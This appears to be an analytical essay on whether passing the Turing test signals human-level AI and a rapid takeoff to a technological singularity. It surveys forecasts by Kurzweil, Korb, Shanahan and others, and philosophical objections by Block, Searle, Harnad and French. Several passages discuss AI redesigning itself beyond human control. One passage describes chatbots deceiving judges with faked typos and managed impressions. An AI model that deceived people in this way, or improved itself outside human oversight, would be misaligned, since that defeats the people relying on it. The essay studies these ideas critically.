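# Human-level conversation and the technological singularity: the case for and against a fast takeoff

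## What exactly is claimed, and who has claimed it?

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which technology changes too fast for people to foresee or control. Most writers who expect a singularity think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. Machines as clever as people would design cleverer machines, which would design still cleverer ones, and human researchers would no longer be involved. Some writers connect this prediction to the Turing test, a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. They think a machine that can pass as human in conversation has human-level intelligence, and that the singularity will follow soon afterwards.

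That view is a chain of five claims:

1. A machine passes a conversational test.
2. The machine therefore has human-level general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, as opposed to skill at one.
3. A machine with that intelligence can improve itself or design better successors.
4. Each improvement makes the next one easier, so progress runs away.
5. All of this happens quickly.

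Anyone can check the first claim by running the test. The other four are inferences, and the conclusion depends on all of them. A person can think conversation is a poor guide to general intelligence and still expect runaway progress from another kind of AI, or trust the test and expect nothing dramatic for decades after a machine passes it. Few of the people cited in this debate have held all five claims.

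### The Turing test

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed the test in 1950. To avoid having to define "machine" and "think", he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game. In its first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions. The man pretends to be the woman, and the interrogator has to work out which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Modern experimenters usually leave out the gender element. Some let the judge talk to a single hidden partner. Others run a three-party test, in which the judge questions both a human and a machine and must say which is the human. A judge who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine 50% of the time, which is the chance level. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not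 Mean the End of Humanity*, report that the three-party version is harder for machines, most likely because the judge can compare the two directly.

People disagree about what counts as passing the Turing test. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Warwick and Shah treat this prediction as the rule because it is the only place where he gave figures. On their reading, a machine passes if judges fail to identify it at least 30% of the time, and an answer of "unsure" counts as a failure to identify it. By that standard, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, passed at the Royal Society in London in June 2014 by fooling 10 of 30 judges. Warwick announced the result as a historic first.

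Kevin Korb, an AI researcher at Monash University, disagreed in *Is passing a Turing Test a true measure of artificial intelligence?* (2014), reading the 30% figure as only a cautious forecast. The blog post *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) sets a stricter criterion, that judges do no better than chance after an open-ended, wide-ranging conversation. Judges had identified Goostman as a machine almost 70% of the time. Turing's own question, whether the interrogator is wrong as often with the machine as with the man, fits the strict reading better. That reading also makes the first claim in the chain much harder to satisfy, and nearly everyone who draws large conclusions from a pass has it in mind.

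Scholars also disagree over whether Turing meant the game to measure intelligence at all. Korb summarizes the 1950 paper as claiming that a machine that can fool people into thinking it is human must be at least as intelligent as a normal human. Warwick and Shah answer that Turing never described his game as an indication of intelligence, human-like or otherwise, and that he expected machine thinking to be very different from a man's. Whether fooling people shows human-level intelligence does not depend on what Turing intended.

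### What "singularity" and "fast" mean

The word "singularity" is older than the chain. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled his colleague John von Neumann talking about accelerating progress and an approaching "singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Von Neumann was thinking of technology in general, but Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the term, applied it to greater-than-human intelligence. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he expects technology to create entities with such intelligence, a change he compares to the rise of human life on Earth, and expects the human era to end shortly after.

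Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, has a friendlier singularity in mind. In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he describes people merging with AI and expanding their minds by a factor of millions. He uses the word as a metaphor for a shift that present-day minds cannot comprehend, and he adds that exponential growth never becomes infinite.

In one argument, the word "singularity" is close to literal. The philosopher David Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, separates two ideas that people often treat as one. In an intelligence explosion, a machine designs a more intelligent machine, which designs a still more intelligent one. In a speed explosion, faster processors speed up the design of even faster ones. Suppose processor speed doubles for every two years of work that designers put in, and human-level AIs running on those processors become the designers. The first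 doubling takes them two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds four, so on paper infinitely many doublings fit inside four years. Physical limits would stop any real process long before that, but the sum shows how a feedback loop can outrun ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time.

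So the word "singularity" may refer to a forecast about technology, superhuman minds, or human minds with machine extensions, or to a curve that becomes vertical. Warwick and Shah use it for the moment when events pass out of human control, and within a few pages they write of the demise of the human race, which is an extra claim and not part of the chain. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* did much to make the subject respectable, avoids the term. In his first chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, he sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under it.

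"Takeoff" refers more narrowly to the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months or less and slow if it lasts years or decades, though some writers reserve "fast" for days or hours, and others time the growth of the economy instead of the growth of the machines' abilities. The speed of a takeoff is a separate question from its date, so a person can believe that human-level AI is five centuries away and that the takeoff will then last a week. The takeoff starts only at human-level AI. If a machine can pass the test while falling well short of general intelligence, years may go by before even a fast takeoff begins.

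### People who hold the later claims

Turing believed something like the end of the chain. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society* from Manchester, he said that once machines began to think, they would not take long to outstrip human powers. He didn't say how long it would take. The remark assumes that machines can think and leaves open how anyone would recognise that they do. Warwick and Shah note that he also expected machines to need humans to maintain them.

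The physicist Stephen Hawking made a more explicit version of the claim famous in December 2014, when he told a television interviewer that artificial intelligence, once humans had developed it, would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. His version includes self-improvement, runaway and acceleration, but not the conversational test. Mark Bishop, a researcher at Goldsmiths in London, thinks Hawking is partly right. Bishop believes computers will never reproduce all human cognitive faculties, but that even machines lacking some of them may threaten mankind's existence. AI may therefore be dangerous without human-level intelligence or a runaway, so refuting the chain of claims would not show that AI is safe.

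Korb comes closest to making the full claim. He agrees with critics such as the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that anything like human intelligence must be able to engage with the real world, and that a typed conversation does not test for this. But he holds that passing a genuine Turing test would be a major achievement, "sufficient to launch the Technological Singularity". He relies on I. J. Good's 1965 argument that people could set a general AI to improving itself, and that the improvements would then build on each other at a rapidly increasing pace.

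If the test leaves out engagement with the world, a machine could pass it and still lack something that self-improvement requires, and Korb does not explain why it wouldn't. Presumably he thinks the abilities needed for a genuine pass are enough for designing software. That might be true, but it is a claim about what AI research consists of, and he gives no argument for it. He also says nothing definite about how long a takeoff would last. The version of his article in The Conversation glosses "singularity" as the point when intelligence takes off exponentially "in robots", but the gloss is missing from the text on Korb's own site, where he complains of "fairly heavy-handed editing".

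He called every forecast that put human-level AI before 2029 silly, and thought 2029 itself very unlikely. He argued that progress in writing software had been painfully slow, and that a model of the human brain, with something like 10¹⁴ synapses, would be many orders of magnitude larger than any software project ever completed. He thought five hundred years a far more reasonable estimate, then partly took it back, remarking that in Turing's day he might have said the same about the Internet. The estimate assumes that a genuine pass requires a model of the brain. Engineers later produced fluent conversation by training language models on text, without emulating a brain, so the estimate is now weak evidence about timing. This does not affect his conditional claim that a genuine pass would set off the rest.

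### Kurzweil's sixteen years

Kurzweil put dates on the chain. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014), he recalls predicting in 1989 that a computer would pass the test in the first half of the twenty-first century, and in 1999 that one would do so by 2029. Most AI experts at a Stanford conference soon afterwards thought it would take hundreds of years, if it happened at all, and Korb still held roughly that view in 2014. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, payable to charity, that a machine would pass by 2029. They took months to agree on the rules.

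Kurzweil maintains that, under the right rules, the Turing test is the right assessment of human-level intelligence in a machine, and that a machine that passes has it. He objected to the rules under which the chatbot Eugene Goostman was tested, because posing as a child with imperfect English was a disguised restriction and five minutes was too short for naive judges. When he tried the chatbot himself, he could not get it to say how many marbles are in a bowl after two are added to two. In 2005 he predicted that no single day would mark the pass. He expected a series of premature claims, which knowledgeable people would debunk, and thought that machines would have passed long before a consensus formed.

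Kurzweil puts the singularity at 2045. His argument, from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, is mostly arithmetic about hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs it roughly as follows. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world will by then be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second. That is about Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's production will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil places the singularity then, rather than in the early 2030s, because he thinks the earlier expansion of intelligence will not be profound enough.

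He bases the arithmetic on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next. He knows that hardware alone is not enough, and for the software he relied on brain research, where he said scanning resolution and database size were doubling about every year. He expected working models of the brain to follow soon after, and computers with both the hardware and the software to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

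AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, found several gaps in Kurzweil's argument. The worst is that he does not explain why society would stay recognisable with a yearly output equal to that of all human brains, but not with an output a billion times larger. His threshold might therefore serve as an upper limit on when something disruptive should have happened, but it is a poor guide to when it will. He also never compares the speed of software progress with that of hardware, so the software may not be ready when he predicts.

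Computing power has also become cheaper too slowly for this calculation. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ computations per second for the same money in about fifteen years is a billionfold improvement, which requires price-performance to double every six months. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the 2005 book came out, and he takes this as a sign that the world is on schedule. Spread over some eighteen years, that increase is a doubling about every sixteen months, which would bring only a few thousandfold improvement in fifteen years.

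Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test in 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045, so it is a mistake to cite him for the view that one immediately follows the other. Sixteen years is a slow takeoff by the usual definition. The 2029 machine also has little to do with the 2045 event. In his scheme, passing the test indicates that the hardware and software curves have reached the human level, and the curves then keep rising until 2045. Kurzweil does believe in feedback, but he applies it to the whole history of technology, and no step in the reconstructed calculation has the 2029 machine rewriting itself.

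### The "blink of an eye"

The most dramatic version of the chain comes from a 2015 paper by Warwick and Shah, in which machines pass the Turing test and "the singularity will be upon us in the blink of an eye". They combined two claims to build this version in order to refute it. They draw the first from Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, who had denied that Goostman passed the test and added that human-level AI was still a very long way off. They take him to mean that a pass would amount to human-level AI. The second is Kurzweil's forecast that human-level AI brings on the singularity, which they equate with the end of humanity. They argue that if both claims were true, Goostman's programmers would have doomed everyone in June 2014. Humanity survived, so at least one claim must be wrong. Warwick and Shah say that Shanahan is "just plain wrong"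 and expressly decline to discuss Kurzweil's forecast.

The joke is good, but its reasoning is wrong. Kurzweil allows sixteen years between the test and the singularity, which would mean 2030 if we count from June 2014. That humanity survived to the end of 2015 is therefore no evidence against either man. Neither Shanahan's remark nor Kurzweil's forecast has the singularity following the test in a blink.

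Warwick and Shah are also a little unfair to Shanahan. His full comment is in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Between the two remarks they quote, they omit a sentence in which he calls the reporting a great shame because it reduces the worth of serious AI research. The line about human-level AI follows that complaint and explains it at least as much as it explains why Goostman failed. His separate reasons for denying that Goostman passed are that Turing never set 30% as the pass mark and that the designers bent the rules by inventing a 13-year-old foreigner. He also calls Turing's thought experiment "fraught with problems". Warwick and Shah still have some basis for their reading, because he adds that Turing would have required much longer conversations as a sign of human-level AI, which implies that some conversation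 would be long enough. They find that absurd, since if ten minutes matter and five do not, some length of conversation in between would be enough to doom humanity.

None of this undermines the paper's main point that a pass shows a machine is reasonably good at holding a short conversation but shows nothing about human-level intelligence. It does mean that the paper contains no argument against self-improvement, runaway progress or a fast takeoff.

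Shanahan himself accepts those later claims, in a faster form than Kurzweil's, but he was noncommittal at first. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), he assumes that human-level AI is possible and would create superior successors, but only for the purposes of the essay, and he notes that human-level AI might never come about. He also sets a demanding standard for "superior", under which a successor must be more than a human-level AI that is faster, larger or more numerous.

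His 2015 book, *The Technological Singularity*, goes further. In *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, a review of the book, Sidney Perkowitz (2016) quotes him as saying that human-level AIs would "almost inevitably" produce superintelligence. They would not need to eat or sleep, their signals would travel in nanoseconds rather than the brain's milliseconds, and they could expand and copy themselves. Shanahan describes a loop in which an engineered intelligence can improve itself, soon leaving ordinary humans out of the process. According to Penguin Random House's summary, the transition from human-level to superintelligent AI "could be very rapid", and the book surveys scenarios without making predictions. The argument depends on someone first building human-level AI. Perkowitz, a physicist, concluded that on Shanahan's account a machine would eventually pass the Turing test, but that the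 book gave little reason to expect superintelligence in our lifetime.

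## Why might conversation be a test of general intelligence, and why might it not?

Shanahan's rapid transition begins only after someone builds human-level AI, so a conversational test matters to the singularity debate only if passing it is good evidence of human-level AI. Some doubters say a machine could pass without really thinking, and others say it could pass and still be unable to do most of what people can do. Only the second objection bears on self-improvement, because a machine could design a better machine whether or not its processing counted as thinking, but not if it could do little besides chat.

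### The case for conversation

Turing chose typed conversation because it hides traits he thought irrelevant, such as looks and physical speed, while letting the interrogator ask about almost any field of human endeavour. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he wrote that it would be unfair to penalise a machine for not shining in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

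Turing's sample exchange moves from poetry to arithmetic to chess. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the hidden player says it never could write poetry. Told to add 34957 to 70764, it waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. It then takes fifteen seconds to find a checkmate in one move. A machine giving these answers would need to know some arithmetic and some chess, and also how slow and careless people are at both. Turing also likened the game to an oral examination, where an examiner finds out whether a student understands a poem or has only learnt it by heart. Such an examination works mainly because the student can't prepare for every follow-up question.

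The idea that conversation could test general intelligence is much older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher, who accepted that machines might do some things as well as people or better. He thought they would inevitably fail at others, because a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, while reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation. Descartes took this as proof that no machine could match a person in everything. His argument also supports the test, because a machine that can cope with whatever a judge types probably isn't relying on a separate arrangement for each question.

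The best-known modern defence of the test is *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004), an essay the American philosopher Daniel Dennett first published in 1985. He argued that people who think the test is too easy underestimate its difficulty by orders of magnitude. He assumed that anything able to win an unrestricted game could also do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things, so a short test could stand in for a long one. He compared it with a test he had made up for great cities, which a city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that has all of them will almost certainly have a thousand other things as well.

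Dennett recognised that his shortcut works only while nobody is trying to game it. If the chamber of commerce of a small town in Montana wanted to be on his list of great cities, it could hire some musicians, a few basketball players and a fish cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. *The flawed Turing test*, a forum post, makes the same point with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people start working towards it. The post predicts that the first machine to pass will lack whatever quality the test was meant to detect. Dennett would say that the conversational test is far harder to rig than the city test, and in 1985 he was right. How hard it is now depends on how much effort people have put into building machines that converse well, and they have put in a great deal.

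Some AI researchers made a stronger claim, that understanding language is "AI-complete". They borrowed the term from the theory of computation, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be converted into it, so that solving one complete problem solves them all. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, applies *AI-complete* to any problem whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence, and gives natural language and vision as examples. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) converts other problems into the Turing test by putting them to the machine as questions during the test. If this is right, engineers cannot solve conversation before they solve the rest of AI. A machine that passed the test would already have every other ability, and self-improvement would be the next step.

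An unrestricted imitation game could include any problem, but a five-minute game includes perhaps a dozen. The machine also has to answer only as well as the human it is competing with. If a judge asks for a faster way to train neural networks, nearly every human will say they have no idea, and the machine can say the same without standing out. The player in Turing's own example avoids writing a sonnet this way. So even a perfect pass would show only the breadth of an ordinary person at a keyboard, who lacks the specialist knowledge of people who design AI systems.

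The label also partly reflected past failures. The Jargon File justifies it by noting that every attempt up to 2003 had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" that language seemed to need. That is decent evidence about the methods people had tried, but it doesn't show that every possible method requires general intelligence.

### Could a machine pass without thinking?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that would pass a conversation test but clearly not be intelligent. The number of conversations two people could type in an hour is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed. A large and clever team picks out the conversations in which one party's side is sensible throughout, and the machine stores them. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds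 the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

Block imagines a machine that responds sensibly to anything said to it, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness belongs to the team that programmed it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

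The obvious reply is that nobody could build Block's lookup table. Block estimates that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour-long conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) also concludes that even a modest version of the table would need more space than the observable universe.

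Block's lookup table only has to be conceivable, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. But someone who uses conversation as evidence of intelligence isn't offering a definition. According to McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot made this reply on Turing's behalf. They read Turing as claiming only that in the actual world, where no such table exists, a machine that does well in the imitation game thinks.

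Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, was unimpressed by the talk of possible worlds and offered a different argument. Programmers often speed up a program by computing its results in advance and storing them. Suppose an automatic process did this to a program that modelled a human mind, replacing all its computing with stored results. This would produce Block's table without a team of writers. McDermott argues that if the original program had mental states, it is hard to say why the optimised version lacks them. The argument is clever, but it requires a working model of the mind to start from.

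For the singularity argument, the reply about size seems to me enough, because any real machine that passes must be doing something more efficient than looking up whole conversations. Block also proposes a hybrid with a modest number of stored conversations and a bag of conversational tricks, which might do as well as a bored or distracted person. That is a real possibility, but it is a much more ordinary objection, since it depends on whether judges would see through the tricks.

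One of Block's examples does matter for range of ability. A man named Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and holds his own. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so that in effect they are playing each other. Anyone who learns this can predict that Jones would be helpless against a single opponent. In the same way, if we know how a system produces its answers, we can predict where it will fail. Block's table would fail when asked for anything new. If asked to design a better AI, it could print only a design that somebody on the team had already thought of.

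Searle published the most famous argument of this kind in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese characters. He matches the shapes against his rules, copies out other shapes and passes them back. To the people outside, the replies look like a native speaker's, but the man understands none of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the conversation.

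The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only a component. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, and perhaps the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does understand it. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics answered that a memorised rulebook of that size might amount to a second mind running on the same brain. People have traded versions of these replies for more than forty years, and I don't think either side has settled the argument.

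Whether machines can improve themselves doesn't depend on whether Searle's Chinese room argument is right. The argument matters a lot for whether machines have minds, but it begins by supposing that the room's replies are as good as a native speaker's, so it doesn't limit what machines can do. If the questions were about chip design and the replies were good, engineers could build the chips.

### Does talk without a body leave gaps?

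Harnad shares Korb's worry about engagement with the world, and he is friendlier to Turing than Searle is. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992), he treats being indistinguishable from a human as a scientific criterion, but argues that typed text is the wrong level at which to apply it. A dictionary defines words using other words, so someone who knew no words to begin with could search it forever without learning what any of them refers to. Words need grounding, which means contact, through senses and action, with the things they stand for.

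He therefore proposed a Total Turing Test, in which the judge can see, hear and touch the candidates, and the machine has to be a robot that can do what a person does. His objection is partly about meaning, like Searle's, and partly about range, because a program that has only exchanged text has not shown that it can tie a shoelace or repair a pump.

The psychologist Robert French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, replied that the harder test is unnecessary because typed questions can already probe bodily experience. He suggested asking "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people pick up by living and could not look up. For example, how good a name is "Flugly", on a scale of one to ten, for a glamorous Hollywood actress, or for a child's teddy bear? Does freshly baked bread smell nicer than a newly mown lawn? The judge would first put a long list of such questions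 to a random sample of people and record the distribution of their answers. In the test, the judge would then pick as the human the candidate whose answers were statistically closer to that distribution.

Some of French's questions are small experiments. In one, a person puts their palms together, folds down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and tries to separate the other fingertips one pair at a time. The ring fingers won't part. French thought that a machine without human hands would need a complete theory of hand muscles to know this.

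French considered the Turing test useless as a measure of intelligence in general, because he thought nothing could pass a rigorous version without a human body and a human life. He compared it with a test that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody ever will. Even a person born with eyes on his knees would fail French's version of the Turing test, because his answers about long trousers and falling off bicycles would be odd. French accepted that a machine that passed this version would be intelligent, but he denied that any machine ever will.

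The best reply came from Peter Turney of Canada's National Research Council, who pointed out in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) that people write down much of what they learn from experience. He used a search engine that indexed about 350 million web pages to count how often words appeared near each other. His method had already scored 74% on a set of synonym questions from an English examination for foreign students, where the average applicant scored 64.5%. For Flugly, he took the pages that mentioned both "actress" and "glamorous" and calculated the share in which a word beginning with "Flu" came within ten words of "actress". He did the same for accountants in films and for teddy bears. Converted to French's scale, the results were 1 for the actress, 2 for the accountant and 10 for the bear, which is the order French had given.

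Turney's demonstration is weaker than it looks. The actress's score rests on one web page and the accountant's on four. Turney turned the questions into searches by hand, although he fixed the procedure in advance and allowed himself one try at each. His scoring also set the lowest result to 1 and the highest to 10, whatever their actual values. French had called Flugly a good name for the accountant, but Turney's method rated it 2 out of 10, so a judge who compared ratings, as French's procedure requires, would have marked that answer as suspicious. Still, by counting words, Turney showed that text contains more of this knowledge than French supposed.

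Language models, which learn from far more text, have since given much better evidence. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of pitches, loudnesses, colours, consonants, tastes and timbres are. Their answers correlated significantly with people's in all six modalities, and their colour judgments reproduced the colour wheel. The models had learnt how colours are arranged from descriptions of them.

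The correlations are far from perfect, and other results show limits to what models can learn from text. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models could acquire some areas of human conceptual knowledge, such as emotion, from language alone, but concluded that other areas still appear to require considerable sensory input. Adding images has not closed the gap. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested a range of models on 1,400 questions about the five senses and a second set on sensory vocabulary. Nearly all of them did significantly worse on the visual tasks than on the others, especially on questions that required spatial reasoning.

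So French was wrong that a machine must have lived a human life to answer questions like his, and Harnad was right that a machine can talk fluently with a patchy understanding of the physical world. The gaps in that understanding matter if better AI depends on work in laboratories and factories, but much less if it depends on software, which is text.

### Is it the machine or the judge that the test measures?

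The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford wanted the field to drop the Turing test. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), they note that psychology students learn early on never to design an experiment that succeeds by finding nothing. The Turing test is such an experiment, because a machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference between it and a human. That failure could mean either that the machine is intelligent or that the judge didn't ask good enough questions. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing which questions are good, and the test was meant to avoid that argument.

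Judges can be very easy to impress. Block describes ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It looked for key words and ranked them, so "My father is afraid of everybody" triggered a stock reply about fathers rather than one about everybody. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

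Suspicious and educated judges do better, but not reliably. Warwick and Shah describe an Oxford philosophy professor and his students who judged nine tests in 2008 and reported in a journal that telling machines from humans had been easy, though they had got only five of the nine right. At the Royal Society in 2014, a judge asked one hidden partner for its name and was told twice that it didn't know. She decided it was a machine, but it was a person. She took the other partner, a program called JFred, to be an American man. It had told her its name was "Red" and accused her, unprompted, of not being American. The result of a three-party test therefore depends on how the human contestant answers as well as on the machine.

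Conversation is also limited as a test by what judges choose to ask. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) classifies the approaches that judges took in a recent experiment. Some tested general or specialist knowledge, while others asked about the weather or what the hidden partner had done that day. Judges' reasons for their verdicts included slang, lowercase typing, the length of replies, and hunches. These methods are reasonable for spotting a machine, but a judge who decides on tone learns nothing about whether the machine can plan a project or find a bug.

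Two replies deserve weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that being charmed by ELIZA is not the same as being fooled in a test, where the judge knows that one of the two partners is a machine and the machine must repeatedly pass as human despite the judge's suspicion. The other reply is that the test can be improved. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) concedes that modern models pass the traditional forms, but argues that a well-designed version would still demand human-level intelligence across diverse tasks. The design certainly affects the results. When Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant mistook the language model for the human.

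A harder test, however, isn't necessarily a better test of general intelligence. Hayes and Ford describe judges at the Loebner competition, a yearly contest for chatbots, who rated one woman as a machine because she produced long, well-written paragraphs. The winning program sometimes "mistyped" a word and then corrected it at human speed. As judges learn the telltale signs, builders learn to hide them, and both sides get better at something that has little to do with general ability. Hayes and Ford say that to win, a program must be an "artificial con artist", always managing the impression it gives. They add that even in humans, intellectual talent doesn't always come with conversational skill. A brilliant engineer may be bad at conversation, and a machine might be good at conversation but bad at engineering.

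A program can pass without conversing. During the 2014 tests, a program called Cleverbot sent nothing, probably because of a technical fault. The judge tried "good day", then "silence is golden", and finally told it that it made great conversation, before marking it "unsure". Under Warwick and Shah's rule, that verdict earned Cleverbot a point. They report several similar cases and note that a computer could pass while switched off.

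A silent machine's success in a Turing test shows a fault in the scoring. The machine can pass this way only if "unsure" counts in its favour and judges assess each partner separately. Warwick and Shah found that their judges did assess partners separately, even with a chatty human in the other window. If judges had to choose which of the two was human, a silent machine would lose to a talkative person nearly every time. Dennett's argument was about a machine that keeps up its end of an unrestricted conversation, so a silent machine is not a counterexample.

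### Does success at conversation lead anywhere?

Warwick and Shah think conversation is one aspect of human intelligence among many. They cite the linguist Noam Chomsky, who wondered why Turing had picked language out of all the ways a machine could display intelligence. Turing would answer that the other aspects show up in conversation. Even if a machine passed Turing's test and turned out to have gaps in its abilities, one could still think of it as most of the way to general intelligence.

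Hayes and Ford say that several founders of AI, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, held the optimistic view that anyone who built a human-level intelligence could get a superhuman one by adding a better processor and more memory. They counter this view with the history of flight. For centuries inventors tried to build machines that flew like birds, copying feathers, flapping and sometimes beaks, and they made real progress only when they stopped imitating birds. Another critic, in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, objects that the test is all or nothing, and so gives no idea of what a partial success would look like. If a machine fools 40% of judges, that does not show in any obvious way how close it is to general intelligence.

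Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, accused researchers of a "first-step fallacy". They get a program to do something impressive in a limited area, assume it is on a continuous line to human intelligence, and count every improvement as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert thought that such efforts always ran into the problem of common sense, the huge unspoken background of knowledge that people bring to any situation. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, put the same error first in her 2021 list of fallacies behind overconfident AI forecasts. She noted that reporters and researchers had repeatedly greeted successes at narrow tasks as steps towards general intelligence.

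Progress in conversation may bring machines closer to general intelligence than progress in chess did. A chess program's skill is limited to chess, while ordinary conversation draws on the common sense that Dreyfus said machines lacked, and a program can't converse well for long without some of it. Dennett made this point, and I think it still holds. Even so, it would be a fallacy to infer how far machines have left to go from how far they have come. Success with judges doesn't show how well a machine would do on a long, unfamiliar task with no judge to impress, such as improving an AI system, so it has to be tested on that kind of work directly.

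## Have machines passed the test?

Language models have passed the form of the Turing test most people now have in mind, a short three-party game that a machine passes if judges do no better than chance at telling it from a human. They passed reliably only when researchers gave them a persona prompt, which tells the model to play a particular kind of person. An older model, with different instructions and no time limit, failed almost completely. The test on which Kurzweil bet $20,000 is longer and stricter than any of these. The first famous announcement of a pass came in 2014, for a much simpler program.

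### Eugene Goostman and the 30% figure

Goostman competed at the Royal Society on 6 and 7 June 2014, and the event closed on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the organisers' press release, describes the set-up. Thirty judges, including an actor and a member of the House of Lords, each held five tests. In each, the judge typed to a hidden human and a hidden machine at the same time for five minutes. Five programs entered, and each took part in thirty tests.

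The university's rule required a program to fool more than 30% of its judges. Goostman fooled 10 out of 30, one more than the nine that would have been exactly 30%. The organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* gives its earlier scores as 25% of judges in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012, so the 2014 result was not a large jump. With only thirty judges, the margin of error on that result runs from roughly 19% to 51%, so the result isn't enough to show that the program had improved since 2008.

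Goostman's main asset was its character. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said that a 13-year-old can claim to know anything, but his age makes it reasonable that he doesn't know everything. Warwick and Shah print a conversation in which a judge, an expert on robots, asked short personal questions in quick succession. The hidden man gave short, dull answers. Goostman gave its height, declined to give its weight because, it said, its grandfather had taught it not to volunteer information, and asked where the judge was from. The judge marked both partners as human, which Warwick and Shah call quite an accomplishment for the program.

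The trick works less well on someone who stays on topic. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his exchange with the program as *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*. When he asked whether a better chatbot could search the web for plausible answers, Goostman started to repeat his question as a statement, broke off mid-phrase to insist on its right to an opinion, and suggested changing the subject. A judge who has to split five minutes between two conversation partners has little time to notice how often this happens.

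Whether Goostman passed depends on what Turing meant by his 70% sentence, which Warwick and Shah read as a pass mark and Korb as a forecast. Many people agreed with Korb. HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* accused the organisers of confusing a prediction about the year 2000 with a criterion for passing. In Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, one article treats the 30% as a prediction and another treats it as Turing's criterion.

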